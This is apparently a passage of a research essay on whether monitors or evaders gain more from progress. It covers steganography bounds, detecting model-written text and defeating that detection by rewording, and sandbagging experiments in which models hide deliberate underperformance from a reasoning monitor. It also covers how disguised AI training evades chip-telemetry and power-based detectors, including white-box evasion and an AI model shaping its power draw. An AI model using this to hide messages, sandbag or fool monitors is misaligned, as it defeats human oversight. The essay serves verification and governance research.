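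A generative model changes this because it calculates the probability of each next word as it produces the text. *Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier* (2023) reports that de Witt and colleagues got strong performance when they applied the coupling approach to two models that are now old, GPT-2 for text and WaveRNN for audio.

In those experiments, "perfect" means that the message-carrying text has the same distribution as ordinary GPT-2 text, not human writing. A monitor who expects letters from a person could still notice that a machine wrote them. To fool that monitor, the evader needs a model that imitates the person well, and better models presumably come closer. Where model-written text is already normal, as in the output of a customer service system, the evader doesn't need to imitate a person.

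### What the hider has to assume

In 2002, *Provably Secure Steganography* by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn analyzed wardens with limited computing time. They measured a warden's success as the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, and called a scheme secure if no warden could raise this difference above a negligible level in a realistic amount of time. They proved that such schemes exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, although nobody has proved that they exist.

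A monitor can't rely on better pattern recognition to detect every hidden message, because it would also have to break the cryptography of any scheme that meets the theorem's conditions.

The conditions are demanding, however. One is that the channel must be varied enough that, at each step, the most likely next piece of innocent material has a probability below one half. A monitor can therefore reduce the room for hidden messages by prescribing the format. A compliance report with fixed fields, rounded figures and a set delivery time gives an evader much less room than a free-form letter. The delivery time matters because the definition of a channel includes timing, which both hiding and detection can use.

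The other condition is that the sender can draw independent samples of innocent material at will, and can return to an earlier point and draw again. Hopper and colleagues called this sampler "the weakest point of all our constructions". A person would probably fail as the sampler, because people can't write independent versions of the same email on demand, and a real warden would exploit that. A language model can easily produce such versions, so one of the least realistic assumptions of the 2002 theorem has become much more realistic for text.

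A warden who can't detect a hidden message may still be able to destroy it. During the Second World War, postal censors crossed out suspicious strings of digits and sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random. Hopper and colleagues point out that a warden with no restrictions could destroy all hidden content by replacing every message with a fresh innocent one. They also proved that hidden messages can survive if the warden can make only limited changes.

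Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, found a further weakness in channels without a secret key. The number of errors needed to destroy such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the length of the material, so spreading a message over more material makes it more fragile. A company could exploit this weakness by rewording an AI system's output before passing it on, but this defense is much less useful to a treaty inspector, who needs the original logs as evidence.

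### The square root law

Most evaders hide messages imperfectly, and those who keep hiding them at the same rate become easier to detect over time. Andrew Ker, Tomáš Filler, Jessica Fridrich and others showed that, under certain conditions, the amount of hidden content an imperfect evader can safely send grows only with the square root of the total material sent.

The reports with tables show why. Over n reports, a difference of δ in the share with tables shifts the count by δ × n, while the random variation in the count grows only as √n. The shift is detectable when it is large relative to that variation, which happens when δ × √n is large. To keep the same risk of detection as n grows, the evader must shrink δ in proportion to 1/√n. If the amount hidden in each report is proportional to δ, the total hidden across all n reports is proportional to n × 1/√n, which is √n.

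If one million elements, such as pixels or words, can safely hide 1,000 units of data, then 100 million can hide only 10,000, so the safe rate falls from one unit per 1,000 elements to one per 10,000. An evader who sends a million elements a day could hide 1,000 units on the first day but only about 50 more on the hundredth. An evader who kept hiding 1,000 units a day would eventually become detectable. The monitor has a reason to keep everything, because the safe limit applies to the total hidden across all the material it can examine together.

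Researchers conjectured the square root law in 2006. Two years later, *The square root law of steganographic capacity* adapted it from batches of objects to a single object and reported experiments with three real hiding methods. The 2009 paper on Markov covers proved the law, assuming that each element depends on earlier ones in a simple, unchanging way and that the hider alters elements independently.

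*Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019), an Oxford student project, repeated the 2008 experiments with newer hiding and detection tools, which had improved a great deal since then. The law still appeared to hold on two large sets of images, though the safe amount seemed to fit √n × log n slightly better than √n alone. With that correction, going from one million elements to 100 million raises the safe amount about 13-fold instead of tenfold.

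The name "law" slightly overstates the result. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking such results "with a pinch of salt", because in other models the amount that can be hidden safely grows in direct proportion to the material. The disagreement is largely about which hiding techniques are realistic. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that a sender who can write the material, instead of only making small changes to it, can exceed the law's limit. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) reports that an image with little texture is much less safe than one with a lot, so the formula can't be used as it stands.

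The law does not apply to a perfectly secure scheme, because δ is zero and no evidence accumulates. The monitor's advantage therefore depends on the medium in which the evader hides messages. It is fairly dependable for photographs, whose true distribution nobody knows, and much weaker for text that a language model produces from scratch.

### How image detectors have done

In July 2018 a General Electric employee emailed a picture of a sunset from work to a personal address. The picture had 40 Excel and MATLAB files hidden in it, but the company's intrusion detection system classified it as an ordinary picture. US authorities arraigned the employee the following April. Vlasov, who describes the case, also mentions malware hidden in banner advertisements, memes and browser tab icons.

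Researchers have tested hiding methods and detectors against each other in public contests. Filler, Tomáš Pevný and Patrick Bas developed a hiding algorithm for one called Break Our Steganographic System. Detectors of that period relied on hand-designed statistical features. Neural networks later outperformed them, and researchers have recently measured by how much.

Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, used 75,000 photographs and four detectors, three neural networks and one older feature-based classifier. The evader spread hidden data over batches of 16 to 4,096 images and used a detector of its own to decide how much each image should hold. For each batch size, they looked for the largest amount of hidden data that kept the monitor's average error at 20%, counting false alarms and misses equally. Under the square root law,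 this amount would grow as the batch size raised to the power 0.5. It grew much faster when both sides had the same detector.

| Evader's detector | Monitor's detector | Evader's strategy | Growth exponent | Safe amount, 4,096 images against 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | The same network | Cautious | 0.79–0.85 | About 80 to 110 times |
| Two other networks | SRNet, a neural network | Cautious | 0.64–0.66 | About 35 to 39 times |
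| Older classifier | SRNet | Cautious | 0.50 | 16 times |
| Older classifier | Xu2, a neural network | Aggressive | 0.13 | Twice |

(The last column follows from the exponents. Some of the curves bend, so it is approximate.)

The growth is probably fast because some images hardly affect the detector, however much hidden data they hold. An evader can find more of these images in a larger batch. Earlier proofs ruled out this possibility, which is reasonable for single pixels but apparently not for whole images.

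The monitor does better when the evader doesn't have the same detector. In Dworetzky and Fridrich's theoretical analysis of the aggressive strategy, a different detector helps the monitor even if it is no better than the evader's. The benefit varied a lot in the experiments, and a cautious evader with a different network still achieved an exponent of at least 0.80 against two of the three networks. Still, the results give monitors a good reason to keep their detectors secret and use several kinds, since white-box evaders have the most favorable results in the table.

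Better detectors also reduced the safe amount directly. When both sides used the older classifier, the evader could hide about three times as much as when both used SRNet. To make up for a safe amount that falls to a third, an evader must send nine times as much material under the square root law, but only about four times as much with an exponent of 0.79. Evaders keep up if they can expand their traffic by more than the required multiple between generations of detectors.

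To save computing time, Dworetzky and Fridrich simulated the detectors' responses from measurements on these images. An earlier study found that this shortcut gave essentially the same growth. For the aggressive strategy, they told the monitor how much hidden data each image would hold, which a real monitor would have to guess.

### How far apart are human and machine text?

Detecting machine-written text is the warden's problem with human writing, H, as the innocent distribution and the model's output, M, as the other. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how well any detector can perform, in terms of the total variation distance (TV) between H and M. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that H and M give to any one event. It is zero if the distributions are identical and one if they never overlap. In the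 example with the tables, it was 0.2.

They measured the detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) gives the bound as:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At a TV of 0.2, this is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At 0.5 it is 0.875, and at 0.02 it is about 0.52, barely better than guessing.

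An AUROC of 0.68 is of little use to an inspector who must keep false alarms rare. By the definition of TV, the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV. With a TV of 0.2 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor catches at most 21% of machine texts. If 100 of 10,000 documents are machine-written, it correctly flags at most 21 of them and wrongly flags 99 others.

Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models improve. They gave some evidence from simulations and estimates, but acknowledged that TV is hard to estimate from a finite sample. The theorem itself doesn't establish the trend. A capable model can imitate people closely, but if its developer has trained it to give helpful, orderly answers, it may write in a way that few people do. The trend is more plausible for an evader who trains a model specifically to imitate H, which can also be the writing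 of one person or group.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the main reply, which is that the bound applies to a single sample and a monitor often has many. If H and M differ at all, a good detector exists given enough samples. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey comparing the two results, explains that the distance between the two sets of samples approaches one exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. In the table example, TV rises from 0.2 for one report to about 0.84 for 50, and the bound on AUROC from 0.68 to about 0.99.

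Both results are correct and mathematically consistent. Which one applies in practice depends on how many samples the monitor has and whether they come from the same source. A teacher with one essay is limited by the single-sample bound, while a platform that can attribute 5,000 posts to one account has a much better chance of detecting machine-written text. But if a person wrote half of those posts, the statistical gap between that account and an ordinary one is only half as large.

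Halving the gap means the monitor needs about four times as many samples for the same accuracy. If the shares of reports with tables were 45% and 55% instead of 40% and 60%, it would take about 200 reports instead of 50 to be right 92% of the time. So if imitation improves enough to halve the gap every year, the monitor's supply of attributable text has to quadruple every year to maintain its accuracy. Equal rates of improvement are not enough for the monitor, because the number of samples it needs grows with the square of the evader's progress.

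### Rewording and false accusations

Sadasivan and colleagues also tested four kinds of detector against an evader who had another model reword the text, several times if necessary. The main tests used passages of about 300 tokens (word fragments) based on news articles. A watermark is a statistical pattern that the developer builds into a model's output to make it easier to detect, which deliberately increases TV.

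| Detector | Measure | Before rewording | After rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark detector | Detection rate at 1% false positives | 99.3% | 9.7% |
| Trained neural network | Detection rate at 1% false positives | 100% | 60% |
| Statistical test that needs no training | AUROC | 96.5% | 25.2% |
| Search through the provider's stored outputs | Accuracy | 100% | Below 60% |

Rewording the text to evade detection did little damage to it. For one of the rewording models, human raters gave high marks to about 70% of the passages for preserving the content and to 89% for grammar or text quality. On a test in which the text had to answer questions, accuracy fell from 97% to 95.5% at worst. These results come from 2023 tests of small language models and the detectors of the time, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's systems. But they show that testing a detector only on people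 who aren't trying to avoid it is misleading.

The AUROC of 25.2% is well below the 50% of a coin toss, so the detector usually rated the reworded machine text as more human than the human text. Reversing its scores would have given an AUROC of 74.8%, which by the bound above is possible only if TV was at least 0.29. The reworded text was therefore still quite different from human writing, but the detector was measuring the wrong difference. Sadasivan and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that the detectors were weak than they are for the limit in their theorem. A monitor who knew about the rewording could have done better, at least until the evader changed it again.

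An adversary can also make human writing look machine-made. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that an attacker can learn enough about a watermark to do this without inside access to the detector. They were mainly worried about damage to developers' reputations and false accusations of plagiarism. Planted false alarms could also use up a monitor's limited number of inspections.

Another weakness of watermarks as an enforcement tool is that they work only if all major developers use them. Otherwise, evaders can pick a model that doesn't watermark its text.

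### When a sharper examiner helps

When the monitor is an AI system, both it and the system it examines improve over time. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) offers a theory of when improving the monitor helps. Mahran describes a monitor by which inputs it can tell apart. Inputs it cannot tell apart fall into one class, and a sharper monitor divides them into finer classes.

Suppose a judge grades worked solutions to a problem with ten possible answers. The reasoning behind each answer may be valid or flawed, which makes 20 kinds of solution, but the judge reads only the final answer and so distinguishes only ten. A system that also checks the reasoning can behave exactly like one that reads only answers, and the judge can't tell them apart. But a system can't fake a distinction it is unable to draw. If it misreads an 8 as a 3, it has to treat the two alike, and the judge will catch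 it if both come up. As Mahran puts it, "discarding distinctions is easy and inventing them is not". Testing can therefore prove that a system can draw a distinction, but it can't prove that an uncooperative system is unable to.

The theory gives a version of Cachin's condition for hidden messages. A monitor that reads outputs one at a time is unable to detect a hidden message if and only if hiding it doesn't change how often outputs fall into each of the monitor's classes. An evader therefore needs to match only these frequencies, not the full distribution of innocent outputs.

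A sharper monitor can help when the evader has tailored the disguise to the old one. Its finer classes may reveal frequencies that don't match the innocent distribution, which raises the detection rate above chance. If the evader reproduces that distribution exactly, every monitor stays at chance, however fine its classes. Similarly, a sharper examiner can
catch a system that hides an ability by copying a weaker system only if the copy is inexact, because an exact copy leaves no trace in the system's behavior. Asking the system harder questions may break a poor disguise, but it doesn't change what the examiner can perceive.

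If an examiner treats failure on its tests as a sign of concealment and tests exhaustively, it will flag every system that is genuinely weaker than itself and never flag a stronger one that pretends to be its equal. Mahran recommends including genuinely weak systems in any trial of a concealment detector, because without them a detector that only picks up weakness may seem to have a good detection rate.

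The theorems concern what is possible in principle and don't establish whether a given system could work out the perfect disguise. They also assume that an examiner either sees a difference or doesn't, whereas real perception is a matter of degree. Mahran cites research finding that language models' ability to hide information grows with their size. But a successful evader must also know how the monitor perceives things, and experiments suggest that this is a real obstacle.

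In a study that Mahran discusses, Li and colleagues (2025) told models to underperform on purpose while a monitor read their written reasoning and answers. Among the attempts that lowered the score, the monitor missed 2–6% when the models didn't know about it and 16–36% when they did, so the monitor still caught most of them. Most of the models also became worse at underperforming when they tried to hide it.

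An examiner with access to the system's internals has more options. Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Noise normally makes a model worse, but when models were told to underperform, it raised their scores significantly in all 17 combinations of model and test, probably because it disrupted the underperformance before it did much damage to their ability. This result doesn't contradict Mahran's theorem, which covers only the behavior of an unchanged system. The evidence is weaker for models that underperform without being told to, because it comes from a single model.

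Adding a second monitor helps only if it can distinguish cases that the first one can't. Two copies of the same software count as one monitor, and two products trained on similar data may not be much better. Mahran most strongly recommends adding a source of information that the examined system can't influence, such as a log it can't write to, and checking that all the sources are consistent. The system can then hide only what every other source also misses. Asking the system to explain itself in the same text stream it already controls adds no independent information.

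## Recognizing hidden AI training from chip signals

Training an AI model requires chips to do arithmetic, which draws power that a monitor can measure. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reported that software had recognized AI training with 95% accuracy on cooperative cloud systems, but that nobody had systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. Researchers have since run several such tests, which are the most direct experimental evidence on whether monitors or evaders improve faster.

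### Why training leaves a trace

During inference, data pass through the model to produce an output, a step called the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each of the model's weights should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a piece of text therefore takes about three times as much computation as running inference on it. After the backward pass, the software updates the weights. The speed of this update depends mostly on how fast the memory can move data, so the chip's power draw briefly dips.

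Training steps repeat in a regular rhythm. In a large run, many chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, and their power draw drops by roughly 30% during the exchange. Inference has a much less steady rhythm because requests arrive and finish at irregular times.

Nvidia's chips also have built-in counters whose readings, called telemetry, describe the chip's condition. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine of these readings: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic into and out of the chip. They took readings about once a second, which doesn't measurably slow the chip. None of the nine reveals code, data or weights. An earlier system that profiled the chip's work in much more detail made that work take 13 to 54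 times as long.

A snapshot of these readings is not enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work on one chip, and 35% of them had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the same range as training. Their detector therefore relies heavily on how the readings change over time.

### Five rounds of evasion and retraining

Rahman and Tajdari carried out 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent Nvidia data center chip. Of these runs, 867 were model training, including 421 attempts to evade detection. The rest were inference or unrelated work, such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and scientific simulation. The detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it classified 30 seconds of readings at a time.

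Over the whole collection, the detector was right 98.2% of the time. It flagged 98.9% of the training and 3.1% of everything else. A day has 2,880 half-minute windows, so a chip that never trains anything would trigger about 88 false flags a day. A monitor would have to look for repeated flags, or make the detector less sensitive and miss more training.

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they designed new evasion strategies against the current detector, then retrained the detector on examples of those strategies. By the end they had 20 families of strategies. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates in each round.

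| Round | Class of evasion | Detector that had never seen a disguise | Detector from the previous round | Retrained detector, on a strategy left out of its training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manipulating how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | – | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, mimicking other work | 0–91% | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training disguised as inference | 52–60% | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined strategies on one chip | 19–100% | 83–100% | 98–100% |
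| 4 | Strategies across several chips | 72–100% | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | White-box strategies | – | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once the detector had examples of a strategy, it caught that strategy every time. Examples of old disguises helped less reliably against new ones. In round 4, they raised the worst result on a single chip from 19% to 83%. But against training disguised as inference and strategies across several chips, the detector from the previous round did no better than one that had no examples of disguises.

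Rahman and Tajdari retrained the detector with one family of evasion strategies left out at a time. It caught an average of 92.2% across the 20 families, and nine of them never escaped detection. The lowest rate matters more than the average because an evader will choose the best disguise. That rate was 43%, for a white-box strategy that used low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of parameters.

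Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the contest structurally favors defenders. Their results support this for a monitor that gets to respond to evasions. In the experiment, the monitor always learned afterwards which runs had been disguised training, and could retrain on exactly those. A real monitor isn't given this information, so it can learn only from evasions it discovers some other way, and an operator who completes one important run before the monitor discovers any has already succeeded.

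There was also only one white-box round. Rahman and Tajdari say more are needed to find out whether resistance to white-box evasion grows or whether an evader with the detector's code can always beat the detector. All five rounds were part of a single project, so they show how each side responded to the other but not how much either improves per year.

The result for several chips is encouraging for monitors because large training runs need many chips, and anyone hiding such a run must also disguise the exchanges between chips. But the tests used at most eight chips in one server, so they did not cover clusters of many servers or training across several sites.

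### Who controls the readings

All of these figures assume that the telemetry is genuine. This is reasonable when a cloud company monitors customers who rent its chips, because the company controls the system underneath. When a regulator monitors the chips' owner, the owner can simply report false values. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that would prevent this:

- a way to read the counters that the operator can't tamper with
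- a signature from the hardware on every reading, so that nobody can replace it or replay an old one
- a check that the monitoring software itself is the approved version

Current chips don't provide tamper-proof readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the H100 has no sealed log, and that an operator with enough control over the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Researchers have repeatedly broken the secure enclaves that might protect such readings, and Nvidia treats advanced physical attacks as outside the scope of its own protected mode.

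Hardware that counts operations and resists tampering is further off. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years, for a total of five and a half to eight years. An evader who needs only new software can respond much faster.

Monfared and colleagues tried to detect hidden activity without relying on trusted hardware. They send the chip a puzzle and time the answer. A chip that is secretly busy answers late, and so does one whose memory is full, because it has to fetch data from elsewhere. They tested puzzles based on searching, long chains of steps, matrix multiplication and memory. The delays revealed activity, but Monfared and colleagues offer them as rough indicators, not proof against a determined adversary. The puzzles also take up computing time and power that the operator would rather use for its own work.

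### A probe around the power cable

A monitor can avoid forged telemetry by using its own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, a newer relative of the H100. They recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary work from 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their detector, another random forest, distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The probe took about ten million readings a second, but accuracy was still 95% at a rate 256 times lower, so a much simpler instrument might be enough.

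They then recorded another 680 traces with four evasion strategies. They trained the detector on three strategies at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. Diluted low-rank adaptation was again the hardest to catch, at 48–88%, a range that reflects the uncertainty from testing only 17 models.

Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a second test that looks for the brief dip in power when the software updates the weights. This raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%. They designed the test after seeing how this disguise got past the first detector, so the 98% is weak evidence of how well the test would detect a new disguise. The result does show that the update was still visible in the current when the first detector missed it.

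They also measured how much evasion slows training, which Rahman and Tajdari did not. The four strategies reduced training speed by 28–69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning, so the same amount of training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. These figures come from four of the models.

In both studies, the disguise that worked best applied to light fine-tuning. Light fine-tuning limits which parameters can change, so it suits small changes to an existing model better than building a new one. Detection was therefore weakest for a type of training that uses relatively little compute, while a threshold such as 10^25 FLOP is mostly aimed at larger training runs. The weak detection is more worrying for a rule against any unapproved training, however small.

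### Recording permitted work instead of forbidden work

Both detectors learn from labeled examples of training, including disguised training. The alternative is to record only the work the operator has declared and flag everything that looks different. Scher and Thiergart had proposed this, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested it in November with a similar probe on one H200. The permitted work was idling, reading prompts and generating text.

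The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained disguised training, across five classes of evasion, although it was built without any examples of training. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor that raises an alarm when three of five successive windows look abnormal. On the test day, training alternated with permitted inference in episodes of 5 to 240 seconds. The monitor caught all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. That count includes 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on.

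One false alarm occurred in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred, and generated text for less than half an hour. With so little data, the false alarm rate during text generation could still be as high as six an hour. Even one alarm per 8.8 hours would mean about 1,100 alarms an hour in a data center with 10,000 chips.

If the reference recordings are wrong, the method fails in one of two ways. In the first, a type of permitted work is missing from all of the recordings, so the monitor raises an alarm whenever that work runs. This makes the monitor useless, but the failure is easy to notice. In one test, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle.

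The other failure gives inspectors no warning. Kimpson used one set of recordings to define normal work and another to set the alarm threshold. When idling was missing from the first set but present in the second, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on permitted work. This can happen by accident, or an operator can cause it deliberately by training while the inspectors record. When training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the threshold, the monitor missed the hidden run that most resembled permitted work. It still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with an ordinary training run would have thought it was working.

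Kimpson proposes witnessing the recordings, making them on several days, and regularly testing the monitor with known training that closely resembles the permitted work. The recordings need to span several days because, with a reference from a single short session, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of the same type of work on other days. Nuclear inspectors who compare a warhead with a template have a similar problem, since they must first establish that the template is genuine.

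Kimpson also trained a detector on labeled examples from the same chip. It too caught all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms during the half hour of inference, while the signature method raised none. The signature method was therefore not clearly more sensitive. Its advantage is that the monitor doesn't need to guess how an evader will disguise training, but an alarm means only that the work was undeclared. During harmless non-AI work that was not on the list, the signature method signaled an alarm almost all the time, while the detector trained on labeled examples correctly ignored the work.

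Detectors trained on labeled examples had more trouble when the examples came from elsewhere. Kimpson built two detectors from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and tested them on the new recordings. The one trained on examples of disguised training caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also flagged every window of permitted prompt reading as training. The other made few such mistakes but missed one of the three runs completely. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the equipment had different settings and Kimpson's versions were less accurate than the originals even on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings. Still, a monitor that develops a detector on its own chips can't assume that it will work on someone else's.

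An operator's list of permitted work would also be much longer than three items from one small model. Every new model or service would need new recordings, and Kimpson did not test how this effort grows.

### One meter for a whole building

Attaching a probe to every chip in a large data center would take a lot of work. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether a single meter on the building's power supply could detect training instead. They looked for the once-a-second rhythm of training in the power draw. This rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so they used a method from sonar that follows a tone as its pitch changes.

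On simulated power data, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It needs only two meter readings a second. The method was then tested against eight evasion strategies used by an operator who knows the detector, its settings and the meter. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid a large share of the windows, with the strongest version hiding 73%.

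A monitor can combine evidence from many windows, though. Within a day, the method caught 87% of the runs that used this disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about one in 1,000 per run. But for nearly all of the remaining 13%, the evidence did not grow over time, so running the test longer would not have caught them. An operator who knows the detector could also find out in advance which runs are likely to escape detection, so 87% may be too optimistic.

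This disguise made the training less effective but did not slow the chips down. In an experiment with a very small language model, the version that escaped detection most often needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, or about 81% more after careful tuning. Another version needed 267% more, and the monitor caught every run of it within six hours.

These results are the most favorable for building-scale monitoring, but also the least certain, because nobody has tested the method on a real building. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements, but had to construct their model of inference themselves. Some permitted work also has a regular rhythm and would cause false alarms. Batteries or other equipment that evens out a building's power draw could hide the rhythm completely, and grid operators already want smoother demand for their own reasons.

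| Study | Signal | Scale | Evader | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own telemetry | Up to eight chips, training models of up to 70 billion parameters | Adapts in each round and sees the detector in the last | 43% detection |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current | One chip, models of 4–21 billion parameters | Four fixed strategies | 48–88%, then at least 98% with a second test |
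| Kimpson | Supply current against recordings of declared work | One chip, a model of 168 million parameters | Five fixed strategies | Misses hidden training if the reference is corrupt |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power supply of a building | Simulation | Eight strategies by an operator who knows the detector | 13% of runs escape after a day |

The detectors use old methods. Random forests date from 2001, and the method for following a drifting tone dates from 1990, but researchers did not collect the measurements until 2026. These results are therefore weak evidence of how much AI progress will help monitors, who could still try far more capable software on the same signals.

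### When the evader can read the detector

Rahman and Tajdari call their white-box round "a disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer stealing the detector from the regulator. Under a treaty between rival states, nobody would need to steal it, because each side would want to examine the detector before accepting its results, to make sure that it doesn't produce false accusations or collect secrets. The evader would then have the code legitimately and could test disguises on a private copy. If so, the white-box evader is the normal case for a treaty, and the relevant figures are 43% and 87% instead of the 92.2% average. Monitors of hidden messages in images did better when the evader had a different detector, and a treaty would largely remove that advantage.

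One reply is that a good detector depends on physics rather than secrecy, so publishing its code does little harm if the only way to evade it is to waste computation. The measurements partly support this, since every strategy Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training, and the most successful one against the building's meter nearly doubled the compute. A company that competes on cost might give up at that point, but a government that wants a particular model badly enough can pay for the extra compute or wait longer for the training to finish.

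A fixed compute overhead for evasion also becomes less of an obstacle as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, as in the invented example earlier, algorithmic progress would offset a doubling of the evader's compute in about seven and a half months. To keep up, monitors would have to find detectors that increase the overhead every year.

Power draw may also be easier to shape than the argument from physics suggests. In an informal demonstration, an AI model scheduled a small but real training run so that the chip's power draw roughly traced the outline of a reclining man. The demonstration used only one chip, and nobody was trying to detect the training. But the AI did engineering work that an evader would otherwise have to do, and none of the four studies tested AI help of this kind.

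Another response is to publish the detector but keep the sampling secret. The operator would know how the test works but not which chips the monitor will measure, or when. Like unpredictable inspections, this helps against an operator who behaves only while being watched, but not against one who can keep up a disguise all the time.

Layered checks are more promising because an evader would have to fool all of them. For 49 of their workloads, Rahman and Tajdari recorded the whole computer's power use with a wall meter, alongside the chip's own telemetry. Some disguises kept the computer's main processor so busy that the machine drew 180–230 watts more than the AI chip reported, compared with 68–80 watts more for ordinary AI and scientific work.

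A chip's power counter, a probe on its cable and a meter on the building all measure roughly the same thing, so combining them adds little independent evidence. Network traffic or a re-run of the declared work would add more. Knowing a chip's location would not, because it doesn't show what the chip is doing.

### Re-running the declared work

Comparing a chip's total energy use with its declared work can rule out only some hidden work, because the energy used per operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much it can rule out, using measurements on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. Declared work in a common 16-bit number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending mostly on the data, while the least energy-intensive hidden operation used 0.51. A monitor can't tell whether the declared work used the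 low or the high figure, so it can't rule out that the difference between them went to hidden work.

If the declared work takes up a share h of the chip's capacity, the hidden work that the energy reading can't exclude, also as a share of capacity, is at most:

h × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26

The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about how much power the chip uses for things other than computation. The hidden work also has to fit into the unused time. Simpler number formats run up to twice as fast, so this limits the hidden work to 2 × (1 − h). The two limits meet when h is about 0.42, where both give 1.16. In the worst case, the meter can't rule out that the chip performed more hidden operations than it could have performed if it did only declared work. This is an upper bound, and the most that Kimpson and colleagues managed to hide was 0.41.

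The bound falls to 0.34 if the monitor re-runs the declared work on its own hardware and measures the energy used. But it stays at about 1 unless the monitor also knows the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet establish. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the power an active chip uses when it isn't computing, the bound falls to 0.059.

Even that share could amount to a lot of computation in a large data center. Kimpson and colleagues don't extend their result beyond one chip, but if the same share applied to 100,000 H100s, the hidden computation could reach 10^25 operations in about 20 days. Energy readings are therefore better as a supplement to other checks than as a way to enforce a threshold.

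Re-running can also check the results. Network taps record the traffic into and out of a group of chips, and a separate server repeats a random sample of the computations to see whether the outputs match. If the server repeats one computation in 1,000, an operator who slips in 1,000 false ones has a 37% chance of escaping detection, and one who slips in 5,000 has a chance of less than 1%. The server can therefore be small. The monitor must still determine whether the declared program is itself a form of training, and it needs a server it trusts. The operator will worry about what that server could leak.

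Engineers have started to build such systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, that combines network taps and recomputation on a rack of H200s. Amodo also provided the chip and equipment for both studies of supply current. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. According to Amodo, that team controls the test plan and publishes its negative findings. This arrangement addresses a weakness of the studies so far, in which the same researchers designed both the detector and the evasion.

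Memory wiping is at an earlier stage. Training has to store its changes to the weights somewhere, so a monitor could periodically make the operator erase a rack's memory, prove the erasure, and reload only approved models. In an initial test by Amodo's engineers, a provable wipe of one rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes of storage untouched, enough to hold many copies of a large model. Long-term storage drives cause most of the difficulty. If operators kept them outside the racks, a wipe might take less than an hour.

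## Training spread over many sites

Probes, network taps and memory wipes work only at sites a monitor can reach. An operator can try to avoid them by dividing a training run among many small, undeclared sites. Until recently, ordinary internet connections were too slow for this, so training a large model required a building full of tightly connected chips. New training methods have loosened that requirement. Their developers mostly wanted cheaper chips or more electricity, but an evader could use the same methods to hide a training run.

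### Why training needs fast links

Data parallelism is the simplest way to split training among many chips. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains it on its own portion of the data. After every batch, the groups exchange the weight changes they calculated and apply the average, so all copies stay identical. The next batch can't start until this exchange ends.

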